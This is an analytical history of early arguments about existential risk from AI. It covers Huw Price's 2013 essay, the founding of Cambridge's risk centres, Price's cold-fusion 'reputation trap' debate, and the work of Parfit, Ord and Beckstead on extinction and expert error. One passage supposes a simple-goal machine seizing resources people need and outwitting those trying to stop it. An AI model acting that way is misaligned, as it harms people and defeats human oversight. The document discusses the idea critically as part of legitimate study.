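The gorilla example shows that a more powerful species can do great harm without malice. It is a weaker guide to how AI would behave, because gorillas did not design humans and could not influence what humans would want. Price and Tallinn make a similar point when they say that people are still assembling the future of AI piece by piece, which they consider the best cause for optimism.

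Finally, Price and Tallinn argue that people should treat AI the way police treat a suspicious package, even if the risk is very small. Police send a robot to examine the package, though very few such packages contain bombs, because being wrong would be disastrous. The comparison is sound but limited, because police know from experience that some packages explode and roughly how to make one safe, and nobody had that kind of experience with superintelligence. Price and Tallinn end with a modest request that people stop treating intelligent machines as science fiction and begin serious research on making them safe.

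### Three propositions

The New York Times published Price's own essay on 27 January 2013. He compares human intelligence to a mountain, such as Mount Fuji, where people have lived for hundreds of generations. Its height lets them dominate the surrounding landscape, and its particular shape has made them what they are. He writes that technology may soon change the mountain or build higher ones elsewhere.

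Price's first proposition is that the level and general shape of human intelligence are highly contingent, a product of biological constraints and accidents. The brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on the energy in food, and evolution had to produce it through small changes to the brains of earlier animals. Price estimates that it needs about 1,000 calories a day, but the usual estimate is about 400, or roughly 20 watts. The lower figure strengthens his point, since a one-megawatt machine would then use as much power as 50,000 brains.

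But removing a constraint does not guarantee any gain. A sperm whale's brain is about five times as heavy as a person's, but whales do not dominate the planet. The first proposition makes it plausible that something could be more intelligent than people, but it does not establish how much more intelligent, or how hard it would be to build.

The second proposition is that this intelligence is nevertheless essential to us, because it is more or less who we are and it explains our success. Price also says that our biological endowment has been nearly constant for many thousands of years, while our power over nature has recently grown enormously. A brain that has barely changed cannot by itself explain that growth. Much of it came from people passing on what they had learned, and Price allows that culture may have played a part.

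One machine with the abilities of one clever person would not control much. To control more, it would also need the knowledge that people have built up, and probably many copies of itself. It might well have both, because people write things down and software is easy to copy, but Price does not argue for this step.

Price's third proposition is that technology is likely to let us bypass the biological limits, either by altering our own minds or by building machines with comparable abilities. If that happens, he thinks, it will not even be clear who "we" are. We might be humans ruled by superior machines, humans with extended minds, or descendants who are no longer human. He does not claim that each of these would be bad. The three propositions imply that the future would be deeply unfamiliar, but he needs a further argument to show that people should worry about it.

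### Don't ask what intelligence is

Price thought the third proposition would meet the most resistance, in particular the claim that machines will probably match human intelligence at some point. Some critics said that nobody knows what intelligence is, so the claim has no clear meaning. Price gave what he called a pragmatist's answer: "Don't think about what intelligence is, think about what it does." People control their environment better than any other species does. The question is then whether machines might one day do that better than people, which can be asked without using the word "intelligence."

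This is a good reply to the complaint about definitions. It also answers much of the objection that computers lack something human, such as the ability to do philosophy or appreciate the sublime, because a machine might not need such abilities to control the planet. Years later, Price gave the same answer to people who asked how he could help set up a centre on the future of intelligence when nobody could say what intelligence was.

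Price, however, uses the word "control" too readily. He tells critics who object to it that their position is weak, because machines already control things such as cars. But a thermostat also controls the temperature of a room. The kind of control that makes people dominant involves planning over years, in situations nobody has met before, often against opposition. A critic can accept that machines drive cars and still doubt that they will gain this kind of control.

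Price's own example has the same difficulty. He describes the worry about "dumb optimizers", machines with simple goals, such as one that makes IKEA furniture and works out that it could make far more by seizing resources people need to survive. Nobody expects an automated furniture factory to do philosophy, he writes, but that does not make it less dangerous. However simple its goal, the machine would have to understand the world outside the factory and outwit the people who tried to stop it. The example shows that a dangerous machine need not have human interests, but it would still need abilities far beyond those of any factory in 2013.

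### The working example and the missing line

Price had two more direct replies to people who thought machines would never get that far. He called the first "the blow to the head". He argued that evolution produced human intelligence, which comes mostly from the matter inside our skulls, where scientists can examine it. Once they understand how it works, they will know how to produce intelligence artificially, at least in principle.

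The brain is strong evidence that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but weaker evidence that people will build it soon, because people can understand how something works without being able to build it. Physicists worked out in the late 1930s how the sun fuses hydrogen, but in 2013 nobody had a fusion power station. Price accepts that biology may already have reached some fundamental maximum, or that the brain may be too hard to understand for the foreseeable future. He then asks whether his readers would bet their grandchildren on either possibility. That question is about the stakes and doesn't make either possibility less likely.

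In his second reply, "the blow from below", Price asks the sceptic how far up the mountain AI could go, and whether a machine could do what our fish ancestors did, or what early mammals did. Wherever the sceptic draws the line, he then asks what biology does next that no machine could do. He has no idea what a plausible answer would be.

This is a problem for anyone who believes in a sharp barrier between minds and machines. A sceptic can avoid it by saying that there is no barrier, but that progress gets harder along the way. Suppose there are ten steps from a fish to a person and each takes twice as much work as the last. No step is impossible, but all ten together take 1,023 times as much work as the first. A researcher who had spent ten years on the first step could agree with everything Price says and still expect the rest to take thousands of years. In 2013 no robot could live in the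 sea as a fish does, so a sceptic could reasonably say that AI had not finished the first step.

Price concludes that he sees no good reason to believe that intelligence will never escape from the head, or that it won't do so on a timescale we could reasonably care about. His two replies support this cautious conclusion. Earlier in the essay he claims more boldly that there are strong reasons to think people are "nearing" the moment when intelligence escapes biology, but the replies give no reason to think that moment is near.

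### Concern or only uncertainty

Price sees "no compelling grounds for confidence" that humanity would survive the change in reasonable shape, and he thinks the lack of such grounds is enough to justify concern.

The inference is missing a premise about the stakes. Someone who lacks grounds for confidence might put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent or at 60 per cent, or might be unable to give a figure. Patients usually want very good grounds for confidence before an operation, but few people demand them before trying a new restaurant, because a bad meal does much less harm than a failed operation.

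Price (2023) supplied that premise ten years later in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday. He argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms, for example, accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in every ten million flights, and Price suggested that rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. By this rule, people who dismiss the danger carry a much heavier burden of proof than people who raise it.

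With this premise, the 2013 argument supports investigating the danger. But the rule alone is too strict, because hardly anybody could show that a powerful new technology has less than a one in ten million chance of ending humanity. Price narrowed it by adding that people should listen to experts. By 2023 he could cite leading AI scientists who were worried, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, although he acknowledged that there were major figures on both sides. In 2013 he had much less expert support to cite. In his essay he mentioned Tallinn and a Cambridge zoologist who feared designer bacteria and found AI risk comparatively far-fetched.

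Price claimed no great expertise, and joked that this might be wise, since the zoologist had told him that even experts do little better than chance in many areas. If that is true of AI, it is as much a reason to doubt Tallinn's confidence as the optimists'. Price wrote that he had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi. Later he told the journalist Richard Sergay, in *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, that the existential risks this century from AI and from synthetic biology were each "certainly non negligible", and at a rough guess between nought and 10 per cent. That range includes nought, so it does not rule out a negligible risk and shows little more than that he was unsure.

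The 2013 essay closes with Tallinn's comparison of research on these risks to a seat belt, which is worth wearing even if an accident is unlikely and even though belts occasionally make things worse. Price adds that people often leave seat belts off in taxis out of optimism or a feeling that caution isn't cool, and he suspects the same attitudes put them off thinking about catastrophe. He asks readers to remember that all the children are in the back of the car.

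A seat belt costs very little, and engineers have tested it in thousands of crashes. In 2013 nobody had a comparable safeguard for AI, so a better comparison would be paying someone to find out whether a seat belt could be made. That is still worth doing if the price is low, but the comparison does not establish how much it is reasonable to spend, or whether spending the money on vaccines would protect the children better.

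### How readers answered

Three days after the essay appeared, Dechter (2013) answered it on a Princeton University website. In *Is AI scary?*, he wrote that he was "not remotely worried". He was a researcher who had spent many months trying to build an AI algorithm with something evolutionary about it, and he felt that this made his pessimism about AI informed. He singled out the passage in which Price says that the brain's tricks are there for our inspection.

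Dechter's experience is good evidence that the methods of 2013 were a long way from human intelligence, but it is little help in predicting the next century or two, the period Price had in mind when he spoke to Crane. Dechter understood that Price was relying more on the size of the danger than on its likelihood, but months of slow progress on an algorithm cannot show how bad the outcome would be if someone eventually succeeded.

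The essay had a warmer reception on LessWrong, an online forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts. The member who started the discussion *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI* found nothing in it new to the forum, but was pleased to see the subject in a mainstream newspaper. Another called it one of the only mainstream articles to show an understanding of how an AI could be dangerous without being malicious, and praised Price for leaving out the *Terminator* films and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A third was impressed that a newspaper had printed a description of human intelligence as the solution to an optimisation problem.

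One member pointed out that Chalmers had already restated the argument in terms of self-amplifying abilities, without relying on the concept of intelligence. Another objected that machine intelligence would itself be biological, since it too would evolve, but others replied that this is not how people use the word "biological".

Some LessWrong members already knew Price as a philosopher. One called him a favourite, and another recommended his work on naturalism and truth as a useful corrective to the forum's usual views. The reaction among ordinary readers of the Times is harder to judge, because the main account comes from the person who began the discussion. That person thought the comments on the newspaper's site all missed the point, was annoyed that none came from LessWrong, and urged members to add some. One member then left a short comment telling readers about Bostrom's institute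 and the Singularity Institute.

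## The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the use of reputation

When the New York Times published Price's essay in January 2013, he and two others had already announced a research centre at Cambridge to study such dangers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was to cover engineered diseases, extreme climate change and other threats as well as AI. Its founders hoped Cambridge's name would help make these subjects respectable. Price later wrote several essays on how a subject loses its respectability, using an example that put his own reputation at risk.

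### Borrowing the university's name

Price began planning the centre in spring 2012 with Tallinn and Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalled telling Rees that some of the subjects they wanted to study had a reputation for being "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, but said that this was why the project was important. Serious risks might be going without attention because they sounded foolish.

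From then on, the founders thought CSER could act as a "reputational counterweight", using the standing of Cambridge and of their distinguished supporters to move neglected risks from the fringes towards respectability. Scholars could then work out which risks needed attention and which they could safely ignore.

The plan makes sense if scholars stay away out of embarrassment. But people trust a university's name partly because universities usually examine an idea before they back it, and CSER was using the name so that the examination could begin. For the endorsement to keep its meaning, the centre would have to be willing to announce that some of its subjects were not worth pursuing, which is hard for any centre whose grants and jobs depend on them.

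### The launch and the wait for money

Newspapers reported the announcement in late November 2012. The founders wrote in their statement, reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk*, that the seriousness of the risks was "difficult to assess, but that in itself seems a cause for concern", given how much was at stake. Price made the same argument in his essay two months later but left out the premise about the stakes. The argument supports studying the risks but does not imply that disaster is likely.

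Journalists tended to focus on robots. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) described the centre's subject as robots taking over the world "Terminator style", and The Mancunion's headline was *Cambridge to begin 'Terminator Studies'*. Higher Ed Dive also mentioned the Terminator films, but listed four threats: AI, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. A LessWrong post, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), collected links from two days of coverage, including a BBC report. Its author had learned of the centre only within the previous hour, although Cambridge had announced the project in April.

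The founders' reputations helped get the story into print, but editors still presented it as science fiction, the association the founders wanted to escape. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who later ran CSER, told the Templeton World Charity Foundation in an interview that he disliked the comparison because a film needs a protagonist and a plot. He said people who think about AI through films therefore consider only a small part of what might happen.

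There was also less to report than the headlines suggested. Associated Press' *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) noted that the launch was still a year away. The centre had no premises and no long-term funding. Tallinn gave money to get it started, a humanities institute at Cambridge agreed to host it, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, managed it part-time while the founders applied for grants. Stephen Hawking and David Chalmers joined its advisory board. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study of CSER's influence, lists the researchers involved. Apart from Price and the economist Partha Dasgupta, who already had posts at Cambridge, none started before April 2015. CSER therefore had famous supporters for more than two years before it had many research staff.

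In 2015 the Templeton World Charity Foundation gave the centre substantial funding for a project called Managing Extreme Technological Risk. One of its five parts was about reputation in science. In the application, the centre's researchers conceded that far more fringe ideas have failed than succeeded. They wrote that scientists normally work out which ideas are right in the end, but that the delay might be extremely harmful when a technology could be catastrophic. In 2017 the centre held a workshop where researchers whom the organisers called "mavericks" described working in disreputable fields, including AI risk, nanotechnology risk and geoengineering.

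In December 2015 Cambridge announced a second centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust over ten years. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) reported in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* that Price and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani would lead it, with branches under Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Shanahan had written for the symposium on Chalmers's paper, though mainly about enlightenment.

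The new centre was to study AI's opportunities and dangers in both the short and long term. The grant shows that a large British charity would pay for serious thought about the future of AI. It is weak evidence that the trustees feared extinction, because someone interested only in jobs or medicine could have supported the same proposal.

In *We need the best of human intelligence* (2016), Price argued for the long-term part with a comparison he borrowed from Tallinn. If humanity were setting out into space in a fleet of giant ships, people would want to know that the ships were safe and that everyone had food, but also where the fleet was going. He thought most discussion of AI was about the ships rather than where they were going.

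The University of Cambridge's *A Fair Go*, a profile published when he retired, records only one regret, that running the centres had drawn him away from philosophy.

### What Cambridge counts as success

The university submitted its case study to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise that grades British universities' research and helps determine their public funding. The case study is a self-assessment, and the university had a financial reason to present CSER well. The university also chose the evidence, much of which consists of testimonials from organisations that had worked with the centre.

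The most convincing evidence of CSER's influence comes from Parliament. In 2018 a paper by Natalie Jones and others recommended that British MPs and peers form a group to represent future generations. CSER's researchers then set up the group with members of several parties and ran its secretariat for a year, so it is easy to believe the group's coordinator, who testified that it would not exist without CSER's research. Lord Bird, who led a campaign for a law to protect future generations, also credited the centre with his draft bill.

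Other items owe less to the centre. Dasgupta, who chaired CSER but was an eminent economist long before it existed, helped to organise a Vatican workshop in May 2014 and urged the Pope to speak about climate change. The university counts the resulting report, which partly informed a papal letter the next year, among CSER's effects.

The university's main example on AI is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which CSER produced with Bostrom's institute. It suggested that researchers might need to assess the risks of their results before publishing them. In early 2019 the AI company OpenAI delayed publishing some of its work. The timing is consistent with the report having influenced that decision, but OpenAI may have had other reasons, and the person who vouched for the connection worked for an organisation that later collaborated with CSER. The report is about harm people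 might do with AI, through cyberattacks or propaganda. None of the effects Cambridge lists is specifically about superintelligence, the danger that had brought Price and Tallinn together.

### The reputation trap

In December 2015 Price published his fullest account of why scholars avoid certain subjects, an essay in the magazine Aeon that he reprinted in his 2022 paper. His example was cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that palladium soaked in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They concluded that atomic nuclei were fusing at about room temperature. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and within months most physicists regarded the subject as disreputable.

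Price called this a reputation trap. Scientists outside the field will not look at new evidence for cold fusion, because anyone who takes it seriously risks ridicule. Scientists inside it already have a bad name, so their evidence persuades nobody. When asked why they ignore recent results, outsiders say they know cold fusion is pseudoscience because experiments failed in 1989. But a failed experiment justifies only a provisional verdict, and somebody has to look at later experiments to learn whether that verdict still holds.

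The early failures were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, report that Fleischmann and Pons claimed to see excess heat in only 10 to 20 per cent of their palladium electrodes, and that a well-known failed attempt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested only one. If the claim were true, a test of one electrode would still find nothing 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A team would need to test between 14 and 29 electrodes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the effect at least once.

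Price accepted that such traps are usually useful, because they help maintain the stability that ordinary science needs. He objected to them where wrongly dismissing an idea would have very serious consequences. One example was cold fusion, which might provide clean energy, and he suspected that some warnings about extreme risks were also of this kind.

His explanation has a weakness. Editors reject bad papers as well as disreputable ones, and outsiders may not be able to tell which reason applied. When a journal declined to review a Swedish paper on cold fusion, Price counted it as an example of the trap, but the editors might have thought the physics was poor. He also told readers that if they considered him flaky without having studied the evidence, their reaction was a symptom of the trap. But a reader with good general reasons for doubt, such as what physicists know about nuclear reactions,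 can fairly reject that diagnosis.

*Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, gave one such reason within weeks. The blogger deferred to the scientific consensus and added that nobody had detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce. The gamma-ray objection is to cold fusion itself and doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. Price's answer in the essay was that the physicists he had asked considered cold fusion highly unlikely but not impossible. That answer is enough only if a very small chance is worth pursuing.

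The episode also shows that a founder's reputation could hurt the case for AI risk as well as help it. Readers began to wonder how writing about cold fusion would affect Price's reputation, and by his account a physicist vetoed a version of the essay for an anthology of Australian science writing. Anyone who already doubted AI risk could point out that a founder of CSER also took cold fusion seriously.

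### Betting on Andrea Rossi

Price had become interested in cold fusion through a bet with a physicist friend. In 2011 a team of physicists in Italy reported particles travelling faster than light, and Andrea Rossi, an engineer from Bologna, claimed to have a cold fusion reactor that produced useful amounts of heat. The friend thought the particles more plausible, because respectable scientists had reported them. Price thought Rossi's reactor more plausible, because faster-than-light particles would overturn relativity, whereas the reactor needed only an unknown way of releasing energy that everyone agrees is there. They bet a dinner on it. The physicists' result soon proved to be an error caused by a loose optical cable.

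By December 2015 Price thought he was more likely to win his dinner bet. Swedish and Italian physicists had tested Rossi's device, once for a month, and reported far more heat than chemical reactions could produce. Rossi had an American patent and a respectable investor, and a larger reactor was reportedly running well in Florida. Price thought fraud or a large, persistent error was still possible but increasingly unlikely, and he expected cold fusion to be mainstream soon.

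The Florida test ended in early 2016. The expert in charge of checking it reported that the reactor gave out many times the energy it consumed. Rossi's backer, Industrial Heat, did not believe the report and refused to pay the $89 million Rossi said it owed him. Rossi sued, then dropped the case in 2017 as part of a settlement. Price went to see a demonstration in Stockholm that November and was unimpressed. In 2019 he wrote that there was evidence of dishonesty in Rossi's dealings with Industrial Heat, though he still thought Rossi might have found something.

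Price had also made more formal bets with several critics, the proceeds of which would go to research on existential risk. He would win if, after three years, either Rossi or Robert Godes, who ran Brillouin Energy in Berkeley, had produced evidence that made it more than 50 per cent likely that his device worked. In March 2019 Price conceded that Rossi had failed but thought it "greatly more likely than not" that Godes had succeeded, mainly because an experienced outside tester had written three favourable reports. A few months later three judges, all physicists, decided that neither man's evidence had met that standard.

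At about the same time, the journal Nature published the results of a search for cold fusion that Google had funded at several universities for about $10 million. The researchers had found no evidence of it. They had also failed to create the conditions in which its supporters expect it to occur, so they thought that continued scepticism was justified but that the 1989 verdict might have been premature. Price was encouraged, because it mattered more to him that Google had thought the search worthwhile than that it had found nothing.

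### What a low bar lets in

These results count more against Price's forecasts than against his rule that the greater the possible harm, the lower the bar for attention. He counted missing a great benefit as a harm, as when hungry sailors sail past an island. He suggested a bar of 5 per cent for cold fusion, and the judges who decided against him were more open than some of his critics to the idea that the field had reached it.

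Google's search for cold fusion was a reasonable use of money even at much lower odds. Suppose a working device would be worth a trillion dollars. If there is a 5 per cent chance that cold fusion is real, a $10 million search breaks even with a 1 in 5,000 chance of leading to the device. If the chance that cold fusion is real is only 1 in 10,000, the search needs a 1 in 10 chance. The right threshold therefore depends on what a search costs and whether it is likely to settle anything, and Price's rule accounts for neither.

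A sensible rule should also cover when to stop. If someone starts by giving cold fusion a 5 per cent chance of being real, and Google's experiments had a one in five chance of detecting a real effect, their failure lowers the figure only to about 4 per cent. If the experiments had a nine in ten chance, it falls to about half a per cent. Price treated Google's search mainly as a sign that respectable people were now interested, and so gave little weight to what it found. In 2022 he put the chance that the Japanese company Clean Planet had cold fusion devices at 80 per cent or more.

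He reached that figure by asking readers to consider a chart of the company's progress. Either the company's claims are true, its staff are sincerely mistaken, or somebody is lying, and the three probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. This is a fair way to make sceptics commit themselves, but it leaves out how unlikely cold fusion was before anyone saw the chart. Suppose a sceptic began by giving cold fusion a one in a thousand chance of being real, and thinks such a chart is fifty times as likely to exist if it is. She should now put the probability at just under 5 per cent, which is roughly Price's threshold for attention but far below 80. Rossi had also had favourable tests and a respectable investor.

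In 2015 Price asked whether a lower bar would open the "floodgates" to bad science, and said he was not sure. By 2022 he had a partial reply. He wanted scientists to give up words such as "crank" and "pseudoscience", which express contempt as well as disagreement. Some might object that this would make bad science harder to keep out, but Price doubted that would be a bad thing. He wrote that police might find crowds easier to control if they could use violence, but that this does not justify violence.

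This is a good argument for treating unlikely ideas courteously, but an editor still has to reject most of them. If two hundred people each claim that their unlikely idea would save the world, somebody must rank the ideas. The size of the promised benefit is a poor guide because anyone can promise a large one, as the mugger does in Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging".

Price also suggested listening to people closer to the evidence. But if ridicule drives almost everyone except convinced believers out of cold fusion research, as his account of the trap implies, then agreement among those who remain is weak evidence, and outsiders' opinions are worth more. In 2004 the US Department of Energy asked eighteen reviewers to judge the evidence that nuclear reactions were occurring, and a third found it at least somewhat convincing. Price pointed out that one was completely convinced, and that one in eighteen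 is more than 5 per cent. A panel this divided suggests that the question was still open, although the proportion of reviewers who believe something is not the probability that it is true.

The rule can also support opposite conclusions. Price's physicist friend noted that cold fusion, if real, might create extreme risks of its own, so a low bar for possible harm is a reason to be wary of the technology as well as a reason to look for it. The rule gives even less guidance for AI. Researchers can test a palladium electrode and lower their estimate of the chance that cold fusion is real when nothing happens, but in 2015 nobody had an experiment that could do the same for the danger from superintelligence. A low bar was a reason to begin studying that danger, and part of the work would be finding out what evidence could count against it.

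### The quarrel with Nature

In 2023 Price applied the rule to Nature. In the editorial against talk of an AI doomsday, its editors had pointed to the harm AI was already causing and called the warnings fearmongering. They suggested that the warnings served technology companies, because the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Price and a colleague, Matthew Connolly, posted a reply in July, and in October Nature printed a letter from them arguing that governments must also deal with long-term risks. Later that month Price expanded the argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar*.

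Price compared Nature's editors to the managers who launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The night before, engineers who had designed the seals in its booster rockets warned that they might fail in the cold. NASA officials reacted with scorn, the engineers' own managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price acknowledged that the cases differed, since the engineers knew their own seals and nobody was about to launch a machine with human-level intelligence. But he argued that the editors could not have had the expertise to be as certain as their dismissal required.

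Price said that people who dismiss the danger bear the burden of proof, as the prosecution does in a criminal trial. The comparison is fair when the question is whether to investigate. But much of the editorial was about what deserves attention now, and a risk can be worth studying even if ministers don't need to spend time on it this year. Price granted that time and money are limited, and said this favoured studying present and future risks together. That would avoid some duplication, but funders would still have to decide which to support first.

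The editors' point about motives also deserves more attention than Price gave it. He thought that decision makers should ignore attacks on the character of people who raise warnings, unless the attacks bear on their credibility. An attack on motives does bear on credibility when a company profits from making its product sound powerful. The same does not apply to Russell, whose concern Price cited.

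In 2026 Price returned to cold fusion with two researchers, Jonah Messinger and Florian Metzler, and accused Nature of having shown the same failing in 1989 and 1990. They quote one of its editors wondering whether "unrestrained mockery" might have finished the subject off sooner. They concede that the journal had reason to be careful, because critics had recently attacked it for printing a paper that seemed to support homeopathy. They also disclose that some of them work in the field.

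Messinger and colleagues make a similar charge against the expert panel that advised the US Department of Energy in 1989. The panel found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would be a useful source of energy. Messinger and colleagues argue that, with so much at stake, it should have asked whether there was convincing evidence that nothing of interest was happening. But one of the panel's chairmen, the Nobel laureate Norman Ramsey, threatened to resign until his colleagues agreed to say that they could not prove or disprove every claim. The panel opposed a special programme but favoured modest support for careful experiments, which is close to what a low bar would justify. The 2004 reviewers gave similar advice, and researchers in the field complain that the money never came.

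## Ethicists who came from global poverty and future generations: Ord, Beckstead, MacAskill, Parfit and Singer

Price's rule about extreme risks depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher at Oxford, gave the best-known account of why human extinction would be so much worse than other disasters when he wrote about nuclear war in 1984. Several younger philosophers who later wrote about AI risk started from his argument. They had also worked to persuade people in rich countries to give more to the poor, and some people who shared that aim came to see global poverty and AI risk as competing causes.

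### Parfit's three outcomes

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. According to the EA Forum's *Derek Parfit*, he thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, since the first war already kills nearly everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could have descendants, while the second would prevent every later generation from existing.

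In a world of seven billion people, a war that killed 99% of them would kill 6.93 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill 70 million more. But on Bostrom's figures, which build on Parfit's estimate of how long Earth will remain habitable, the second war would also prevent about 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million times the number who would die in the first.

The comparison of the two wars counts a life that never begins as a loss. Parfit argued that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody. Suppose a woman who conceives now will have a child with a disease that kills at 40, and if she waits two months she will have a different, healthy child. Waiting is better, though the child with the disease would have no complaint, since that child would otherwise not exist. This is convincing, but she has one child either way, so it does not show that a world with more people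 is better, as the comparison requires.

Parfit came to believe that any life worth living is good in itself, and that adding more such lives always adds value. Beard and Kaczmarek explain the problem this caused him in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*. If enough lives that are barely worth living can have more total value than a smaller number of excellent ones, the larger population is better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and spent decades looking for a theory that avoided it. He died in 2017 before finishing, though Beard and Kaczmarek think he left all the parts the theory needed.

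Parfit was more confident about timing. In 1984 he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He thought humanity would soon have greater powers to transform its surroundings, itself and its successors. If it used them wisely for a few centuries, its descendants could spread through the galaxy and would be much harder to destroy. MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) quotes Parfit's practical conclusion: "What now matters most is that we avoid ending human history."

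None of these passages mentions AI. "Successors" could include machines, but Parfit did not say so. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, he said that human history might soon end, though probably not through nuclear war, and gave a really large asteroid as the simplest example of what could end it. He proposed settling other planets, which would help against an asteroid but much less against a superintelligence able to follow people there. Parfit argued that extinction would be uniquely bad, and other people applied that premise to AI.

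### Toby Ord and the chance that the experts are wrong

Toby Ord trained as a mathematician before becoming a moral philosopher at Oxford, and his early work was on global health and poverty. He decided to give a significant share of his income to the most cost-effective charities he could find. When others asked about doing the same, he set up Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. It launched in 2009, according to LittleSis' *Toby Ord*.

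Toby Ord worked on both global poverty and human extinction for years, although his publisher's biography (Hachette Book Group, *Toby Ord*) presents his career as a move from the first to the second. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discussed the destruction of the Earth the year before the society began, and all three writers gave Bostrom's institute as their address. Ord was still publishing on cost-effectiveness in global health in 2013.

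The 2008 paper is about what to believe when an expert reports that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Call the disaster X, and let A mean that the expert's argument is sound. The expert has estimated the probability of X given A, but people need the probability of X, which is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

The second term of the sum is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is. In the paper's example, which Bostrom borrowed in 2013, both chances are one in 1,000, so a reported risk of one in a billion becomes about one in a million.

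If the chance of disaster given a flaw is 1 per cent instead, the total is about one in 100,000, and all but a ten-thousandth of that comes from the possibility of a flaw. The total has risen tenfold because of one number that nobody can measure, and Ord and colleagues acknowledge that this term is the hardest to estimate.

They had some evidence for the other term. Journals retract only about one paper in 16,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best. A paper can also contain a serious mistake and never be retracted. Studies found that hospitals, where mistakes can kill, gave the wrong dose in about 1 or 2 per cent of cases.

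Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay generates heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they predicted, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

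Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle accelerators, which some people feared might create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the planet. A safety study for an American accelerator had used an argument of about thirty steps to put the risk from such matter below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk the study reported. The study had in fact ignored a selection effect that Bostrom and Tegmark pointed out in 2005, when the accelerator had already been running for five years.

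Ord and colleagues then turned to the Large Hadron Collider, which was about to start near Geneva. Suppose society will accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the physics. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth must be below about one in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody could claim a figure that low without a substantial argument, and they asked for more analysis by people both inside and outside physics.

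They argued that this reasoning does not rule out every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world, but where there is no plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also applied the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and people should take expert figures at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate rises to about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

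The paper does not discuss AI, and nobody in 2008 had a calculation about superintelligence comparable to the physicists' calculations about black holes. The formula matters most where experts are very confident that nothing will go wrong. If a risk is already estimated at 10 per cent, allowing for mistakes may change it only to 10.001 per cent. They point out that the formula also lowers very high estimates. For example, someone might argue that AI has a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone. If that argument has a one in ten chance of being flawed, and the risk is 5 per cent if it is, the total falls to about 90 per cent.

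### Beckstead and the far future

Nick Beckstead wrote the fullest philosophical case in these years for putting the distant future first. He too had a background in charity work. *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser, 2013) lists him as a former director of research for Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, named after the movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and had recently joined Bostrom's institute.

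In his doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argued that what matters most in expectation, from a global perspective, is to do what is best for the general path along which our descendants develop over millions of years or longer. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* reports the kind of figure he had in mind, at least a 1 per cent chance that humanity survives another billion years. That chance alone gives humanity an expected future of ten million years, or 10¹⁴ lives if a billion people are alive at a time and each lives for a century.

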